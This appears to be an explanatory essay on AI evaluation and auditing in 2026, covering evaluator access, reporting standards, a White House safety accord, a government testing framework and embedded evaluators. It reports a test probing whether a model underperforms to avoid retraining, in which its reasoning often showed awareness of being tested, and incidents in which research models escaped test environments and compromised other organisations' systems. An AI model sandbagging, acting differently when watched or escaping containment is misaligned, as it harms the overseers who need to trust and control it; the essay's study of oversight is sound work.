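The Network's guidance doesn't specify what access developers should give evaluators. OpenAI shares its models' written reasoning with evaluators who need it to assess deception or awareness of testing. Apollo Research's test of GPT-5.5 shows why this is useful. Apollo led the model to believe that a high score might get it retrained or block its release. GPT-5.5 still answered almost everything correctly, so it did not seem to be underperforming on purpose. But in 52% of these samples, its reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with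 none in the control condition, so the result was less reassuring than the answers alone suggested.

Canada's AI Safety Institute covers reporting more fully in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the Canadian ministry ISED. The Institute asks evaluators to disclose the purpose, method, exact model and settings, limitations and any conflicts of interest, and to give confidence intervals for almost every result. Neither the Network's guidance nor OpenAI's list mentions conflicts of interest, which readers would want to know about when the developer paid for the evaluation.

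The Canadian institute warns that a model that answers 87 of 100 questions correctly may be no better than one that answers 83, because their 95% intervals overlap (the interval for 83 is 74% to 89%). The conclusion is correct here, but overlap is an unreliable test of whether two scores differ significantly. If the higher-scoring model had answered 93 correctly, its Wilson interval would be about 86% to 97%, which still overlaps with the other model's. But the ten-point difference would be statistically significant, with an interval of about 1 to 19 points.

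The Canadian institute also thinks evaluators should withhold a large share of their questions. In 2024 the Frontier Model Forum had suggested publishing some and hiding the rest. The institute adds that a developer could use the published questions to generate similar ones and train on those. For dangerous subjects, evaluators can describe how they made and checked the questions without revealing them.

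### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that the accord is "morally binding" and leaves room for later federal legislation. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) is more critical, summarizing the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

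The accord originally set no deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the companies later agreed on them at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, and that the White House published them on 3 December. By 31 December each company must form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

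Auditing a company's controls is different from testing its models. Suppose a company promises to test every new model for hacking ability before its staff can use it, and to block any model that scores above 50%. An auditor checks whether the company kept that promise, and could find from the records of 20 models that staff had used two of them before the test. An evaluator measures a model's hacking ability by giving it the challenges, and might find that it scores 65%. If the company's test were saturated or its grading program misread the answers, the company could follow its rules and still release a dangerous model.

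Audits of controls can also catch problems that a model test would miss, such as monitoring that covers only some of the places where staff use the model. So a company needs both audits and model tests, but the published deadlines don't require any particular test of a model. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the original pledge as one to work with "auditors or evaluators", which would allow a company to choose either.

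The deadlines are also in a slightly odd order, because the companies must hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. The standards are internal, so six companies could write six different sets. Hiring the auditors early could help if they get to criticise the drafts. If they can only check whether a company complies with its own standards, a company with weak standards will find it easiest to pass.

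### The unpublished testing framework

Separately, Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that let the US government examine the most advanced models for national-security risks for up to a month before release, if the developer agreed (Newsday, 2026). An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

A month is short for a full evaluation. The first two tiers of UK AISI's 2024 plan alone could take the whole month, and a worrying result in the fourth week would leave no time for an uplift study unless the developer chose to wait.

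The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework for these tests. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House had not disclosed the document, the metrics or when companies would start using the framework. Goryachev's blog post *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (2026) adds that officials reviewed the framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and that it involves "trusted partners" and a classified threshold. On 9 September a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

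The government has good reason to hide questions about weapons, and perhaps the score at which it becomes concerned, but not the whole framework. It could publish the risks it tests for, how it checks its questions and what happens after a bad result, much as the Canadian institute advises. Without that information, outsiders can't tell what it means if a company announces that its model has been through the government's tests.

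### Access without standards

Many of the arguments in 2026 were about how much outsiders should be able to see. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed incidents in which research models escaped their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. He credits the companies for reporting this but points out that nobody outside them could have discovered or verified it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that testing the final version of a model could not have caught one such incident, involving the AI company Hugging Face, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside a company with the same access as an employee.

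Under a new arrangement with Anthropic, six METR evaluators have access comparable to an employee's and can publish without a veto, according to Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. METR's earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's own report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes say that Anthropic redacted nothing and that their conclusions stayed the same.

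Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states the main objection in its title and raises the question of how to make the results of this access useful. An evaluator may read every document in the company and still run a test with a faulty grading program, or spend six months in meetings without checking a single claim. Access produces evidence when an evaluator uses it to run a test that the company could fail and publishes the outcome.

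Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes something close to this, but only for the risk that a model secretly works against its developer. The developer makes specific safety claims, and the evaluators try to verify or falsify them. For example, evaluators could falsify a claim that monitoring software covers every internal use of a model by finding one use that it missed. Because the developer chooses the claims, it could pass easily by making only modest ones. Evaluators should also be able to report which important claims the developer declined to make.

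Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. An industry standards body would have the technical knowledge to write common rules, and it could stop the six companies from each inventing their own minimum. But the companies would then be writing the rules for their own audits, and those rules would probably be too general. The Frontier Model Forum's brief, which drew on experts from member companies, stayed very general. Independent evaluators and government institutes would need enough votes in the standards body to insist on stricter rules.

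People who want to start evaluating before the standards are ready often have an interest in the results. Apollo Research has taken steps to become an embedded evaluator and also offers a monitoring product. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting company that helps businesses adopt AI, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. That is a useful minimum, but a consulting firm that profits from the spread of AI may still be reluctant to publish alarming findings. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports wider doubts about the field's independence and its science.

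Their argument is still good. The government institutes learned how to make their scores comparable by running tests together, and waiting for a complete standard would have delayed that. Companies are also already using models internally while people discuss how to audit them. Readers may mistake an early audit for a certificate of safety. Auditors can reduce that risk by reporting on particular claims instead of giving an overall pass, and by stating their method, the limits of their access and who pays them. They also need to be free to publish a finding that a company's minimum standards are too weak, and the accord's published deadlines do not guarantee that freedom.
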